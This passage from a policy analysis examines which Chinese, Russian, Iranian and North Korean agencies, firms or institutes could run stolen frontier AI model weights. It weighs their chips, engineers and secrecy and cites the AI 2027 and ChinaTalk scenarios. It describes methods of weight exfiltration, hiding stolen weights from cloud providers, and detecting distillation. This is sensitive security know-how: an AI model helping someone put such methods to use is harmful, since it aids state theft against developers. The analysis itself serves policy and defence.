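The agency could keep the weights and only answer other agencies' questions, much as Bletchley Park sent out decrypted messages but kept its machines. This would let it watch for misuse and cut off anyone who was careless, but it would also see every question. An army missile designer might not want to show the MSS what he was stuck on, so the agencies with the most valuable uses could be the least willing to accept this arrangement.

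If the agency had the chips but couldn't run the model efficiently, it could borrow engineers from an AI company and keep the file inside its own building. The CIA and the Air Force ended their dispute in a similar way, with Air Force pilots flying the CIA's planes over Cuba. The engineers would go home knowing what the model could do, and their colleagues might wonder where they had been. But the agency could watch a dozen engineers more easily than a whole company with its own copy.

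If the agency let a company distill the stolen model, the new model would have different weights, so comparing them with the original's would be of little use. But the new model's answers might still reveal its source. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the answers of larger ones and could identify each small model's teacher with near-perfect accuracy. They needed an earlier version of the small model for comparison and access to the probabilities it gave each token. Anyone can get both if a company publishes the weights of each new version, as many Chinese companies do.

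Another method needs only text. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that the method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of every model tested, even after other groups had trained those models further. After distillation, te Lintelo and colleagues could still detect the hidden mark they had designed in about 80 percent of texts.

But identifying the teacher doesn't reveal how the company got the answers. Chinese companies already distill American models through paid accounts, so if OpenAI proved that a Chinese model had learned from GPT, most people would assume the company had used such accounts. That explanation wouldn't work for a model OpenAI had never sold. The company could wait until OpenAI released the model, but by then its competitors could distill it too.

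## Which Chinese organization would most likely run a stolen model?

In China, a stolen model would probably go first to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) or the army's hackers, because they are the most likely to steal it. Either could run a copy without help. Whether the model stayed with the organization that stole it would depend on what the leadership wanted it for and how easily that organization could bring in people who know more about AI.

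### The spies and the soldiers

An MSS branch like those in Jiangsu or Hainan may have hackers and a front company, but it probably doesn't have a spare data center. If it stole a model, it would have to ask headquarters or a local company for machines, so at least one more organization would soon know about the theft.

Little is public about the MSS's own AI experts, but it apparently pays for outside ones. In September 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that the China General Technology Research Institute funds academic research to improve the MSS's spying. ChinaTechNews' *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that more than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to the institute's projects, which covered AI, cybersecurity and ways of hiding messages. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". If MI5 is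 right, the MSS can get help from experts without telling them much, but that would be harder with stolen weights because the experts would have to work on the model itself.

The army's hackers belong to the Cyberspace Force, which dates from April 2024, when China abolished the Strategic Support Force. That force had combined the army's space, cyber and electronic warfare units since 2015. *A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) explains that the cyber branch became the Cyberspace Force and now answers directly to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. Much of the new force comes from the old Third Department, which included Unit 61398, the hackers who worked for a steel company.

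The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) lists the Cyberspace Force's five regional reconnaissance bases, three research institutes for work such as computer design and signals intelligence, and a university with schools of cryptography and cybersecurity. In late 2024, the force recruited computer scientists and cryptographers from top civilian universities. Judging by these facilities and recruits, the force appears to have every kind of specialist it would need to run a stolen model.

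According to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, China created the Strategic Support Force partly because cyber, space and information specialists kept their people and methods to themselves, and to some extent they continued to do so inside it. Specialists who wouldn't share with colleagues under the same commander are unlikely to volunteer a stolen model to the MSS. But dissolving the force removed a layer of command, so Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, could now directly order the Cyberspace Force to hand over a model.

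The Cyberspace Force looks better prepared than the MSS to run a large model, but perhaps only because the army publishes many of its purchases and recruitment notices, while the ministry publishes very little.

### State laboratories and arms makers

Several state institutions have scientists and experience with secret work. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, built the Tianhe supercomputers and is probably China's closest equivalent to Los Alamos. The Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on computer vision and robots, and holds patents on air combat algorithms. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own language models.

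China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) is a state-owned maker of radars and other military electronics, with dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. One of its institutes, in Nanjing, designs command systems and won a $5.1 million military contract for a system that gathers and analyzes large amounts of data. CETC could put a stolen model into army command systems, but it has no public record of building or serving frontier models.

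Recorded Future (2025) describes a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defense institute proposed training a military language model on intercepted communications, satellite data and reports from spies. Doing this with a stolen model would require bringing the weights and the secret files together. The spy service might be unwilling to give the institute the weights, and the army might not trust the spy service with the files.

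### The companies

Huawei, Alibaba and the state telecom operators have far more computing power than the institutes. Huawei also makes the chips that a secret project would most likely use. It has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so it has less to lose from exposure than Alibaba. A Reuters review carried by BusinessWorld found demand for and use of Huawei's chips among organizations affiliated with the army.

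DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer chips but some of the country's best AI engineers. Of the three, Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has the best-documented links to the security services, but they are weak. A joint investigation by two congressional committees found that people associated with the Cyberspace Force's 1st Bureau, which is thought to handle cyber espionage, had visited Z.ai's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed, and they could have been prospective customers.

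Bloomberg found a second link. Four of Z.ai's founders took part in research partly funded by the institute MI5 warned about, according to EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026). MI5 did not mention Z.ai or that project. Academics take money from many sources, so this doesn't show that the founders worked for the MSS or knew who was behind the grant. But the MSS could easily get an introduction to them.

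### How the state could bring in a company

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep its secrets. It also lets the intelligence services form partnerships with companies and individuals and give them work. The MSS could therefore ask DeepSeek's engineers to get a stolen model running and forbid them to talk about it. But DeepSeek couldn't use the law to demand a model that the MSS had stolen.

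The Party has other ways to influence companies. A company with at least three Party members generally has to let them form a Party organization, which gives officials a contact inside. The state also owns "golden shares" in parts of some technology companies. These are small stakes with special powers, such as a board seat. According to the joint investigation's report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), leading Chinese AI developers are losing a lot of money and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse a secret project, and it might welcome one that came with chips.

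China also has a policy called military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi made much more important. It aims to let the army use civilian technology and civilian companies compete for military contracts. The government now uses the term less in public. The policy gives a company and an army unit an ordinary reason to work together, so a contract to run a secret model might look much like any other.

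Because of these ties, the leadership could arrange within days for a company to run the model if it wanted to, but the ties are not evidence that a handoff would happen. Deciding whether to let the secret out of the service that had it would be harder than arranging the handoff.

### Who supplies the army with AI

The best data on the army's AI suppliers come from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024. It identifies 1,560 winners and looks closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts.

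Of the 338, 243 (about 72 percent) were companies that did not report any state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned firms or the research institutions. But state-owned firms won much larger contracts, averaging $747,340, compared with $170,048 for the other companies and $161,438 for research institutions. As a result, state-owned firms received about 63 percent of the money that went to the three groups. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned firms or institutions with long-standing military ties.

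CETC won 90 contracts and the Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92, five of which went to its Institute of Automation. Another 114 went to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the army. One of the seven is the Nanjing university whose engineers helped Xu Yanjun, the MSS officer, decide what to ask foreign aviation experts. iFlytek Digital, a speech recognition specialist, won 20 contracts, the most of any company without reported state ownership.

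The contracts don't show that CETC or a drone maker would run a stolen model, because the researchers counted drones, simulators and robots as AI, along with language models. The contracts were also small. The average contract for a state-owned firm would buy about 25 chips at the $30,000 each that Chinese universities paid. All the contracts with published prices came to $535.5 million, which would buy about 18,000 chips if the army bought nothing else. The largest AI companies work on a much bigger scale.

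The data also leave out secret contracts, as McFaul and colleagues point out, and a contract to run stolen weights would certainly be secret. The notices do show that the army routinely buys AI from civilians. For example, 100 Trust, a private company, has clearance for classified projects and has won some of the army's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek. A unit with a stolen model might hire a firm like that to set it up, and the firm's technicians would then have access to the weights.

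### What the army does with Chinese models

The army has been trying to run Chinese language models on its own networks since at least October 2024, when it asked for Z.ai's models on an office network. In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice in May named four model families, including Moonshot's Kimi, and required them to work without an internet connection. IANS, citing the congressional investigation, reports these notices and another for a medical records system.

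Other requests concern hacking. In July, the army wanted DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where hackers practice, and listed "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" among the uses. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that a unit in Anhui had asked for the same two abilities in March 2025. It also found a request for a DeepSeek model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack". CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* reports that the military is strongly interested in systems that process huge amounts of public information to help commanders make strategic decisions.

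These are only requests, and the committees found no live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes a debate about DeepSeek among the army's experts, some of whom hope to use it throughout the command system. The committees' chairmen also want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, which gives them a reason to stress the military connection.

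Still, these notices are important evidence about who could run a stolen model. A unit that has put DeepSeek on an isolated network already has the servers, cleared technicians and users it would need to run OpenAI's weights. It would mainly lack inference software for the unfamiliar architecture.

Military researchers have also trained their own models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarizes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. The review found that researchers in military and security-linked institutions had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small, specialized models that run on local machines. If the Cyberspace Force had a stolen model, it could let these researchers distill it, which would spread the model's abilities through the army without the weights leaving one building.

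### A collective led by one company

In the best-known forecast, *AI 2027*, a company runs the stolen model. The forecast drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, China's leader begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, and the best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company that stands for China's leading AI developer. The government builds a huge data center for it at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80 percent of new chips.

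In early 2027, the leadership orders its spies and cyber force to steal the best American model. With help from someone who has administrator access, they take the weights in under two hours, about 4 percent from each of some 25 servers. DeepCent runs the model to speed up its research. The United States tries to sabotage DeepCent in return but does little damage, because the data center is cut off from outside networks.

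The company gets the model because, by the time of the theft, the leadership has already picked the company to use it, given the company chips and put it behind tight security. The spies steal to order, much as Soviet spies did for the arms ministries. They can't keep the model for themselves, because the leaders planned the theft and would ask where it was.

That could plausibly happen if China's leaders believe that AI research will decide who is ahead. By December 2026, though, there was no public sign of a collective like DeepCent's, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing. If hackers stole a model now, the leadership would have to choose among these companies or create a new organization, and the service could use the delay to make itself hard to replace.

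### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

In July 2026, ChinaTalk imagined a different case, in which the Chinese company Z.ai builds a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed the White House. It sketched three ways the Chinese government might respond.

In one outcome, Z.ai publishes the weights. In another, ministries and important state firms get the model first, to fix their own systems, while the MSS looks for ways to use it against foreigners. Officials keep postponing the public release because nobody wants to be blamed for it. In the most secretive outcome, the MSS and the Cyberspace Force test the model, and the state keeps the full version for itself. Z.ai gets a lucrative contract and sells the public a weakened version, and other companies have to give Z.ai some of their computing power.

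Four of the writers gave probabilities.

| Writer | Public release | State and trusted firms first | Kept for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Jordan and Lily doubt a full state takeover because private companies have done so well on their own. Jordan thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on for breakthroughs. Irene points to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons program.

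Events since then have favored Aqib. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download this Chinese model, although regulators had been considering limits on foreign access to the best models. Popa (2026) reported in July, in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, had argued that security comes from openness. Irene could still be right, since the state might have an even better secret model.

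These scenarios are relevant to a stolen model because the same officials would again weigh a hacking advantage against economic growth, and secrecy against the need for skilled engineers. In both restricted scenarios, Z.ai stays involved after the state takes an interest because nobody else can maintain and improve the model. A stolen model would also need engineers to do that work.

But Z.ai would have its own model from the beginning, so the security services would have to persuade the leadership to take it away. The services would already have the weights of a stolen model, so a company would have to persuade the leadership to let it run the model. Publicly releasing a stolen model would also be almost unthinkable, because the real developer would recognize its weights. The September release therefore shows that China's leaders will tolerate the public release of a dangerous model, but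 not that the MSS would give up a secret one.

### Does a good Chinese model make theft pointless?

Five months passed between Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview and the report that a free Chinese model could match it at building hacking tools. If the MSS had stolen Mythos Preview at the start of that period and taken a month to get it running, its hackers would have spent about four months better equipped than anyone using a free model. If it had stolen the model three months before Anthropic revealed it, the advantage would have lasted about seven months.

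Four months is long enough for a hacking campaign. It may also be long enough to find weaknesses in encryption and start reading stored messages, which would stay readable after the model was out of date. AI research could benefit for longer, because researchers who get ahead can use what they learned to build the next model. A few months' lead over a free model is worth very little for writing software, answering customers or summarizing reports.

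Good Chinese models remove the reasons to share a stolen model widely before they remove the reasons to steal it. A ministry that wants help with paperwork can use Qwen. Hackers, codebreakers, weapons designers and AI researchers would still want the stolen model, but the hackers and codebreakers already work for the services that would have it.

The committees also describe a Chinese strategy of winning customers abroad with cheap open models, and quote a government order to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". China now has more to lose, so a cautious leadership might keep the stolen model away from its most successful exporters to avoid driving those customers off.

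But China's models might not stay this close to American ones. The committees conclude that much of the Chinese models' progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. If American developers kept their best systems to themselves or got better at stopping distillation, the gap could widen, and stealing a model and sharing it with companies would both become more attractive.

### Four possible operators

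The table gives rough probabilities, based on judgment, for which organization would be running most copies of a stolen model six months after the theft. The last column assumes a 60 percent chance that the state mainly wants a tool for spying or war and a 40 percent chance it mainly wants faster AI research.

| Main operator | If for spying or war | If for AI research | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
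| The MSS or a military cyber unit | 70% | 15% | 48% |
| A company working for the state | 15% | 60% | 33% |
| An institute or military university | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| A new central body | 5% | 20% | 11% |

The answer depends heavily on why the state wants the model. If the chance that it wants the model for spying or war fell below 45 percent, a company would become the most likely operator. The estimate is 60 percent because Chinese state hackers already use AI in their attacks, and the services could start using a stolen model this way at once, with a few hundred chips and no outside help. The estimate would be much lower if China's leaders had come to share the view of AI research in *AI 2027*.

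A service would be most likely to keep the model if its hackers came across the weights without having been ordered to steal them, if the developer didn't know about the theft, and if the service already ran Chinese models on its own machines. Outsiders would see very little, because a few servers are easy to hide. One possible sign would be Chinese state hackers giving up their accounts with American developers while their attacks improved. But the hackers might have switched to a free Chinese model, so investigators would also have to show that the attacks were beyond what free models can do.

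A company would be more likely to run the model if the leadership had ordered the theft for AI research, or if a service couldn't get the model to run well. DeepSeek looks like the strongest choice. Its engineers are very good at running large models cheaply, it already works with Huawei's chips, and its models are popular with the army. It could also use Huawei's machines if it didn't have enough of its own. Z.ai has closer known links to the Cyberspace Force but a larger foreign business to protect. Signs that a company was running the model might include a sudden improvement that its published research couldn't explain, senior engineers who stopped publishing, or answers that resembled those of an American model that had never been sold. Travel bans on researchers would be weaker evidence, since DeepSeek's researchers have reportedly already had their passports taken away.

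To run a stolen model, an institute would need its own supercomputer and a particular job for the model, such as weapons design. The National University of Defense Technology is a better candidate than the Institute of Automation or Shanghai AI Laboratory, which have more contact with foreign scientists. Outsiders might notice a supercomputer closing to civilian users, as happened with some projects at Los Alamos, but they would have trouble telling whether it was running a stolen model, a Chinese model or ordinary military work.

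A new central body would make sense if the leadership wanted to use the model for AI research and didn't trust any one company or service with it. Stalin's Special Committee is the obvious precedent, and Irene's reasons for expecting secrecy would also apply. But China would have to take chips from companies that need them and move well-known researchers out of their jobs, which would hurt the companies that have kept it close to the frontier. A central body would also be the hardest arrangement to hide. Foreign governments could watch for a big new data center with no obvious customers, a sudden drop in chip deliveries to companies, and researchers from rival companies disappearing at about the same time.

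## Who could run a stolen model in Russia, Iran or North Korea?

The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Russia, Iran and North Korea share the rest with all other countries, and sanctions limit what they can buy. All three have skilled government hackers, but they have far fewer companies, laboratories and data centers than China does. The organization that stole a model would therefore be more likely to run it than in China.

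### Russia's spy services

Any of three Russian services could steal a model. The SVR, the foreign intelligence service, is probably the strongest candidate because it specializes in quiet break-ins that last for months. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that SVR hackers had been reading its executives' email, and two months later it said they had also reached some of its source code. Microsoft's data centers host OpenAI's models, so the SVR has already broken into a company that holds frontier weights, although nothing suggests it came close to accessing the weights.

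The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, is better known for sabotage, such as its attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The FSB, the main domestic security service, also spies abroad and sometimes works with criminals. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with directing the theft of data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the criminals they worked with allegedly used his access to look for gift cards and credit card numbers. A criminal who helped the FSB steal a model could likewise keep a copy for himself.

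Russia's intelligence services don't always tell one another what they are doing. CrowdStrike, an American security company, investigated the 2016 hacking of the Democratic National Committee and found two Russian groups in the network. Western governments later linked the groups to the SVR and the GRU. The two had separately stolen the same passwords and seemed unaware of each other. Russia could therefore end up with two secret copies of the same model.

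### Sber, Yandex and the state institutes

Two Russian companies have the engineers to run a large model well. Sber, a state-controlled bank, makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, a search company, makes the Alice AI models. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* describes them as the leaders of Russian AI, while a growing number of other companies adapt free models.

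Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls projects like Sber's GigaChat niche products for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. Sber can't challenge OpenAI from that niche, but it would be well placed to get secret government work because state agencies are already its customers.

Neither Sber nor Yandex has much American business to lose. The United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Sber in 2022, and Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors in 2024. So the threat of an American blacklist would deter them less than it might deter Alibaba. But Sber still wants chips from Chinese suppliers, and those suppliers have to worry about sanctions themselves.

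Politics would make it hard to sell a stolen American model to the Russian public. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) recounts how former president Dmitry Medvedev attacked Yandex in May 2024 because its voice assistant wouldn't answer a question about monuments to a Ukrainian nationalist. An assistant that told customers Crimea belongs to Ukraine would cause a bigger scandal, so a company would have to retrain the model before selling it, whereas hackers and codebreakers wouldn't need to because its political answers wouldn't matter to them.

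The Russian state also has its own institutes. The Kurchatov Institute grew out of the laboratory that received stolen atomic papers, and for years its computing center processed data from the particle collider at CERN in Switzerland. Rostec, a state conglomerate of arms and electronics firms, could use a model for weapons design. The army has Era, a research campus on the Black Sea where conscripts with science degrees serve in laboratories. None of the three is known for building or serving large language models.

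They would probably need help from Sber or Yandex, whose engineers might not be eager to give it. Experts told Fortune (2022) that most of Russia's best AI engineers worked in business or academia and were generally reluctant to do military work. Many have since left Russia. Dobrynin reports that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's technology workforce, left in 2022. A developer of Sber's image model joked that almost all of Russia's best people in that field had ended up in one rented apartment in Yerevan. But Russia still has plenty of good engineers, and a service needs only a few of them to run one copy.

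Russia's best-known published rules on AI safety, a national code of AI ethics that Sber and Yandex helped launch in 2021, wouldn't cover most of these organizations. The code is voluntary and applies only to civilian systems, so a spy service or an army laboratory could run a stolen model without violating it.

### Russia's chips after the October strikes

The best-documented large AI computers in Russia date from before the invasion of Ukraine and use Nvidia's A100, which has about a third of the H100's computing power. The figures for Yandex's three machines come from Yandex's *Supercomputers* and ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) and *Galushkin* (2021), and the figure for Sber's comes from Data Center Dynamics.

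| Supercomputer | Owner | A100 chips | Memory per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 | 80 GB |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 | 40 GB |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 | 80 GB |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | More than 700 | 80 GB |

Yandex's 3,776 chips are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. At a conservative 222 tokens a second per H100, they could run more than 5,000 agents at once, enough for several large hacking campaigns but only a tenth of a research workforce of 50,000. A single copy of a model the size of DeepSeek V4 would fit on three of the 199 servers in Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer.

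Sber probably has more chips than the table shows. An expert close to its AI team told Dobrynin that the company had accumulated around 9,000 chips since February 2022, but Dobrynin couldn't confirm this. They would equal 3,000 H100s if they were all A100s, or 9,000 if they were all H100s. Adding Yandex's machines gives 4,200 to 10,200 H100-equivalents, at most about half a percent of what China has within its borders. Other Russian organizations own chips too, so the national total is higher.

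In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centers belonging to both companies. Four specialists interviewed in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought the computing equipment was seriously damaged. The buildings draw in outside air for cooling, and soot in that air can short-circuit the electronics. Later that month, Yandex said that none of its three supercomputers had been damaged and that it was moving them to new sites, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026).

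Yandex's account of the damage is more likely to be right, even though the company had reason to reassure its customers, because the specialists were inferring it from the design of the buildings. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the facilities hit that month held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months. A spy service would therefore have good reason to run a stolen model on a few servers in an ordinary office building rather than in a famous data center.

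Russia would struggle to buy more chips quickly. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) cites figures from the Russian company Kodik showing that the number of AI servers imported without the manufacturers' permission fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Delivery times rose from two months to six. Free models were only about five months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building hacking tools. A service that ordered servers after stealing a model like that could still be waiting for them when a free model caught up, so it would have to use chips already in the country.

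The alternatives to smuggled Nvidia chips aren't much better. Russia's most advanced chipmaking aims only for 65 nanometers, according to Tom's Hardware. That technology is about two decades old. Sber wants Huawei's chips, but www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are competing for the same limited supply. ByteDance alone ordered $5.6 billion worth of chips early in the year.

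The Russian government can take computing power from companies that already have it. On November 2, Putin signed a decree that makes private data centers reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity for the state, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). Открытые системы's *Частные ЦОДы обязали зарезервировать 10% мощностей для нужд государства* (2026) says that owners must hand over this share within a day of a government subcommission's decision, and that the subcommission also caps the price.

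The decree is meant to keep information systems running, and it doesn't mention stolen models. But a tenth of the chips that Sber and Yandex are thought to have would equal roughly 400 to 1,000 H100s, more than the 225 needed for a thousand hacking agents. Borrowing a few servers informally would be more discreet than going through the subcommission, because a service that did so would have to give some explanation to the subcommission's members and the data center's owner.

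### Would stolen weights help Russia?

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Russia also tries to steal the best American model in early 2027, but fails because it waited too long and hadn't infiltrated the right places. Its spies get some research secrets, but these "aren't very useful" without a major AI project at home.

This seems right for research secrets. If Russian spies stole a training method that halved the computing power needed for a given result, Sber's 9,000 chips would do the work of 18,000, but Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 in 2024, according to Dobrynin. The company that invented the method would also still be using it.

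Kiselev recalls that Loren Graham, an MIT professor, told Russian executives and officials in 2016, "You want the milk without the cow." Graham meant that they wanted technology without the property rights and courts that help produce it. Stolen weights would give Russia that, at least for spying and war. An SVR analyst with access to three old servers could ask the stolen model the same questions as an OpenAI employee, though the model would be outdated within months.

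*AI 2027*'s argument also applies to weights when they are used for AI research. A model that makes research five times as fast, like the one in Banerjee's example, multiplies whatever research a country already does. If Russia's effort were a fiftieth the size of OpenAI's, the model would raise it to only a tenth of OpenAI's without the model. Russia would therefore probably steal a model for hacking, codebreaking or weapons work, most of which its spy services and army already do.

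### Iran's Guards, ministry and universities

Iran has two likely thieves, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and the Ministry of Intelligence. The Guard Corps is a military force separate from the regular army, with its own intelligence organization. The ministry is part of the civilian government. The two are longtime rivals, and both hack through private companies as well as their own staff.

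One of these companies, the Mabna Institute, shows how a contractor might treat a stolen model. In 2018, American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with using it to hack more than 300 universities around the world, largely on behalf of the Guards. They allegedly stole more than 31 terabytes of data, nearly 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4. Two websites then sold stolen academic material inside Iran. One sold copies of papers, and the other also let customers log in to foreign university libraries through professors' hacked accounts.

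Iranian universities were among the customers. A contractor like this could also sell a stolen model, either as copies of the weights or as access to a copy it ran itself. The Guards might not object, since they tolerated or perhaps encouraged the trade in academic papers. But a frontier model would be a weapon, whereas papers have little military value, so the Guards would want to know who else had it.

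Iran's AI expertise is mostly in its universities. The best known is Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which the European Union first sanctioned in 2012 over its links to military and nuclear work. In March 2025, the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif researchers and meant to work without the global internet. The government has cut Iran's access to the global internet during unrest and war, so it has an unusually strong reason to want a model on its own machines.

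Private companies are less likely to run a stolen model in Iran than in Russia or China. Kiselev writes that Iran had a technology boom in the 2010s, with local versions of Amazon and Uber, until members of the elite expropriated the businesses and many entrepreneurs gave up. An Iranian company that ran a valuable stolen model would have good reason to fear expropriation too.

There seems to be no reliable public count of Iran's AI chips. Amirkabir University of Technology unveiled the Simorgh supercomputer in 2021 with an announced speed of 0.56 petaflops. Russia's Chervonenkis reached 21.5 petaflops, about 38 times as fast. Any count of Iranian machines from before the fighting of 2026 is best read as an upper limit, because strikes and power cuts may have disabled some.

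American sanctions ban almost all technology sales to Iran, but Iranian buyers have decades of practice getting electronics through middlemen. Two or three servers would be a small order for them and would use about 20 to 30 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. Iran could therefore probably run a copy for a few hundred analysts or hackers. Running a thousand agents would be much harder, and large-scale AI research seems out of reach.

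Iran adopted a national AI strategy in 2024, but it is mainly a plan for developing the country's AI industry. It would probably not affect how the Guards ran a secret model.

### North Korea's hacking bureau

North Korea's one obvious candidate is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, which handles most of the country's foreign spying and hacking. *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (2026), a report from the Washington human rights group HRNK, calls the bureau the Kim regime's "precious treasured sword" in its subtitle.

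In March 2025, Daily NK, a news site in Seoul that relies on anonymous sources inside North Korea, reported that Kim Jong Un had ordered the bureau to set up a unit called Research Center 227 to develop hacking technology, including with AI. Daily NK later reported that the center works around the clock and responds to information from hacking groups abroad. If these reports are right, the hackers who stole a model would already report to a unit that wanted it.

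The evidence for the center is thin. The original report relied on a single source. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) also mentions the center, but cites unspecified "reporting" that may well be the same article. 38 North adds that North Korea is setting up similar AI research units near universities that train its hackers and AI specialists, such as Kim Chaek University of Technology and Kim Il Sung University.

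Both universities publish research on machine learning, so the bureau could probably find people who understand how a large model works. Engineers who have kept one running across several servers must be much rarer. But the bureau can order graduates to work for it, so it wouldn't face the reluctance that Russian engineers have shown. It would also have little reason to give either university a copy of the model.

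North Korea can also collect AI secrets by getting its people hired. Thousands of North Korean IT workers use false identities to do remote jobs for foreign companies and send most of their pay home. 38 North describes one who got an interview with an AI company through a recruiter in Florida. He copied the live subtitles into a chatbot and read out its answers. The same day, about 20 other companies expressed interest in him for AI development roles.

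Most of these workers take the jobs to earn money, but 38 North reports that some have permission to steal their employers' technology. They could bring back code and learn how to run AI systems. Stealing a frontier model's weights would be much harder, because a new remote employee would rarely have access to them.

Outsiders don't know how many AI chips North Korea has. United Nations sanctions ban most sales of electronics and machinery to it, so any advanced chips must arrive through smugglers. It could afford them. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to buy 50,000 chips at the $30,000 each that Chinese universities paid. Smuggling in and powering that many chips would be difficult, but a few servers would be manageable.

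North Korea has no known public rules on AI safety. The bureau and Kim would decide what precautions, if any, to take with a stolen model.

### Selling the model instead

North Korea might prefer to sell a stolen model rather than run it. It has sold missiles to several countries, and Iran developed one of its main missiles from a North Korean design. 38 North notes that North Korean IT workers sometimes steal from an employer and then demand money. The bureau could likewise threaten to publish a developer's weights unless the company paid.

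Banerjee guesses that a stolen model might sell for $100 million or more. That would be a good sale but not a spectacular one, since the Bybit theft brought in 15 times $100 million. He also assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy. On that assumption, the possible buyers are China, whose own hackers might already have the model, and perhaps Russia, which would like to join the race.

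Russia and Iran need the money less. They would be more likely to trade a model for something they couldn't easily buy, such as chips, air defenses or help with a weapon. In either case, the seller could keep a copy, so the model might end up with both a small operator in the country that stole it and a much larger one in the country that bought it.

### Borrowed chips and foreign hosts

Renting chips abroad would be cheap. DeepSeek valued its own chips at about $48 each per day. At that rate, 16 chips would cost less than $800 a day and 225 would cost about $11,000. North Korean workers already know how to get through identity checks with false documents, and they could open a cloud account the same way.

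The main danger to the thief is that the cloud company could discover the weights or cut off the account. Some Nvidia chips can encrypt what they are processing so that the owner of the machine can't read it. Developers use this to protect their weights from theft, but a thief could also use it to hide stolen weights from a cloud company. The protection isn't perfect. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese hackers get past it to steal the model, and someone with physical access to the machines, such as the cloud company, has more ways to attack it.

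Smuggling in hardware would let Russia run the model at home. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk* found that server parts from Taiwan, China and South Korea still reach Russia through shell companies with no website or phone number. More than half of the data centers built in Russia in 2024 were for government-affiliated customers, so a few extra servers for a state client would attract little attention. But Dobrynin notes that Nvidia won't honor the warranty on smuggled chips, so the operator would have to keep spares.

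The third option is for a friendly state to host the model. Russia has already prepared for something similar. Putin's November decree also allows foreign computing capacity to temporarily support Russian information systems, according to Радіо Свобода's *Путін зобов’язав приватні дата-центри у РФ резервувати 10% потужностей для потреб держави*. Iran or North Korea could ask Russia for help, and any of the three could ask China.

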